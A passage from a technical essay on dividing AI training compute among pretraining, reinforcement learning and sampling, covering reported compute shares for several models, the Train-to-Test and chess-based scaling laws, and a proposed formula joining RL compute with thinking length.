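Early reasoning models used little compute for RL compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Including all the later work on R1 brings the total to only about 5.5%. DeepSeek's own GPU-hours suggest a lower figure for R1 than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about 20%.

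Epoch AI estimates far lower shares for two other models, under 1% for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both first learned from stronger models' reasoning traces, so they inherited some of the benefit of RL.

Some coding models reportedly now use more compute after pretraining than during it. Digital Applied, a company blog, relays Cursor's account that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a Cursor graphic that attributes about 85% of the model's total compute to Cursor's additional training and RL. That would be nearly six times the compute behind the base model, Kimi K2.5. The 85% includes training other than RL, and both reports are second-hand.

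Cursor's position is also unusual because Moonshot AI had already paid to pretrain Kimi K2.5 and released the weights. A company that starts from a free model has good reason to put most of its budget into later training, even if that would be a poor split for a developer that also has to pay for pretraining. Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with ten times more total compute.

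The largest developers publish less about the split. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a note on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this total includes RL. RL compute for those models would therefore also be below 10^26 FLOP, but its share of the total could be 5% or 80%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development.

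Less direct evidence also suggests that the amounts have become large. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the field to pretraining in early 2023, because complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming too demanding for most groups. Overall, the evidence suggests that RL has grown from a few percent of training compute to a large share for at least some coding models, but it doesn't support a figure for the industry.

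### Joining pretraining to sampling

The calculations so far are for a fixed base model. A developer training from scratch also has to choose the model's size, which affects the compute needed to generate each token. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) connect this choice to the number of samples a user will draw, an approach they call Train-to-Test scaling.

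Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOP, because each token needs about two operations per parameter to compute a prediction and four more to update the weights. Drawing $k$ samples takes about $2Nk$ FLOP for each token position. For a fixed budget at use, $C_{\text{inf}}$, the number of samples is therefore

$$k = \frac{C_{\text{inf}}}{2N}$$

For the same sampling and training budgets, a model with a tenth of the parameters can generate ten times as many samples and train on ten times as many tokens. For example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as training one with 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The larger model has 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule of thumb for pretraining, and the smaller one has 2,000.

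To find the best size, Roberts and colleagues add a term for repeated sampling to a standard formula for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

The loss falls as the model, its training data or the number of samples grows, but each further increase lowers it by less. $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become, and the researchers fitted the other constants to 106 trained models. They also fitted a second formula that predicts pass@k directly and allows for some questions being much harder than others. Under both formulas, the best model was much smaller than the usual rule suggests and was trained on far more tokens per parameter. The researchers then trained models of this kind, which outperformed conventionally sized models with the same budgets.

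These models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and none of the eight test tasks involved code. With a weak verifier, a larger model that gives better single answers may be a better choice than pass@k suggests. The formulas also don't include RL or chain-of-thought length.

Train-to-Test scaling also keeps the budgets for training and use separate, so it can't tell a developer how much to move from one to the other. But its cost formulas give a useful rule for when the two are equal. If a model generates $G_{\text{total}}$ tokens over its life, running it costs $2N G_{\text{total}}$, which equals the pretraining cost of $6ND$ when

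$$G_{\text{total}} = 3D$$

A model trained on 14 trillion tokens has used as much compute for answering as for training once it has generated 42 trillion tokens. At 20,000 tokens per answer, that takes about two billion answers, whatever the model's size. Older models, which gave short answers, needed many more of them to reach the same point than models with long chains of thought do.

### Joining pretraining to RL

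Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how to divide a budget between pretraining and RL. Doing this with ordinary language models would have cost too much, so they used chess. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Their formula for the score is

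$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

$L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens. The function $f$ gives the score at a reference amount of RL compute, and $g$ gives the points gained with each tenfold increase.

More pretraining therefore raises both the model's score and its gain from further RL. Suppose one model scores 40% at the reference amount of RL compute and gains 8 points per tenfold increase, while a better pretrained model scores 50% and gains 10. With a hundredth of the reference compute, they would score 24% and 30%. The better model's lead grows from 6 points to 10 as RL continues, so pretraining and RL are complements in this example.

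In the chess experiments, a lower pretraining loss almost always meant a higher score after RL, and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster during RL. The best share of compute for RL rose with the total budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. When the budget is small, RL compute is wasted on a weak base model. As the budget grows, further pretraining brings smaller returns, so a larger share should go to RL.

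These shares are far below the 50% implied by Ord's account of Grok 4, but they don't show that xAI used too much RL. The chess budgets only went up to 10^21 FLOP, at least several thousand times less than a frontier model uses, and the best RL share was still rising. The best share also depends on the measure. RL clearly raised pass@1 but barely changed pass@16 for the larger chess models, so a developer who plans to sample many answers may want more pretraining.

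Shen's team found the same pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using checkpoints trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They didn't test code, and the evidence there is only partial. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that extra pretraining on code lowered the model's loss and improved its performance after RL. That fits the first part of the formula but doesn't estimate the best split.

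The formula also helps to explain how models with similar pretraining losses can differ in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL that follows. According to Radar Digital, his figures show nearly identical losses for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, although their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and 140. In the formula, these models would share the same $f$ and differ in $C_{\text{RL}}$. RL alone may not account for the rise, because 3.7 Sonnet could also think for longer. The matching losses support Ord's guess that 3.7 Sonnet had much the same base as its predecessor.

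### RL compute and thinking length together

The scaling laws in this section cover different parts of the problem:

| Study | What it varied | Tasks | Model size | Fitted on code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | RL compute | Mathematics, with one joint run on code | 8 billion parameters, and one larger model | Yes, in the joint run |
| Cheng and colleagues | RL compute | Mathematics, code, planning | 14 billion | Yes, with weaker predictions |
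| *IsoCompute Playbook* | Rollouts, problems and updates | Mathematics | 4–8 billion | No |
| Roberts and colleagues | Model size, pretraining tokens, samples | Eight language and reasoning tasks | Under 1 billion | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Model size, pretraining tokens, RL compute | Chess, with a check on mathematics | Up to 1 billion | No |

None of these laws covers RL compute and thinking length varied together on code, which is what a developer would need to divide a budget between them. The simplest formula for it would add an interaction to the two log-linear trends:

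$$S = a + b\log_{10} C + d\log_{10} \ell + e\,(\log_{10} C)(\log_{10} \ell)$$

Here $S$ is the score, $C$ is RL compute and $\ell$ is the number of tokens per problem. Ten times more RL compute adds $b + e\log_{10}\ell$ points. If $b$ is 1 and $e$ is 2, it adds 7 points for a user who allows 1,000 tokens per problem and 11 points for one who allows 100,000. If $e$ is zero, it adds the same amount for both, and the simple rule for the best split holds.

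The closest experiment is again from Khatri's team, who trained one model with a limit of about 14,000 tokens per rollout and another with about 32,000. The longer limit slowed progress at first but led to a higher performance ceiling, so it helped only with enough RL compute. This suggests that $e$ is positive, but the experiment was on mathematics, compared only two limits, and varied the training limit instead of testing each model at several lengths. ByteDance's coding study tested a much wider range of lengths, but its token axis excludes training compute.

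The grid of repository experiments described earlier would give an estimate of $e$ for code. Some of its token budgets should exceed the training limit, because otherwise a low ceiling on thinking length could be mistaken for a weak interaction.
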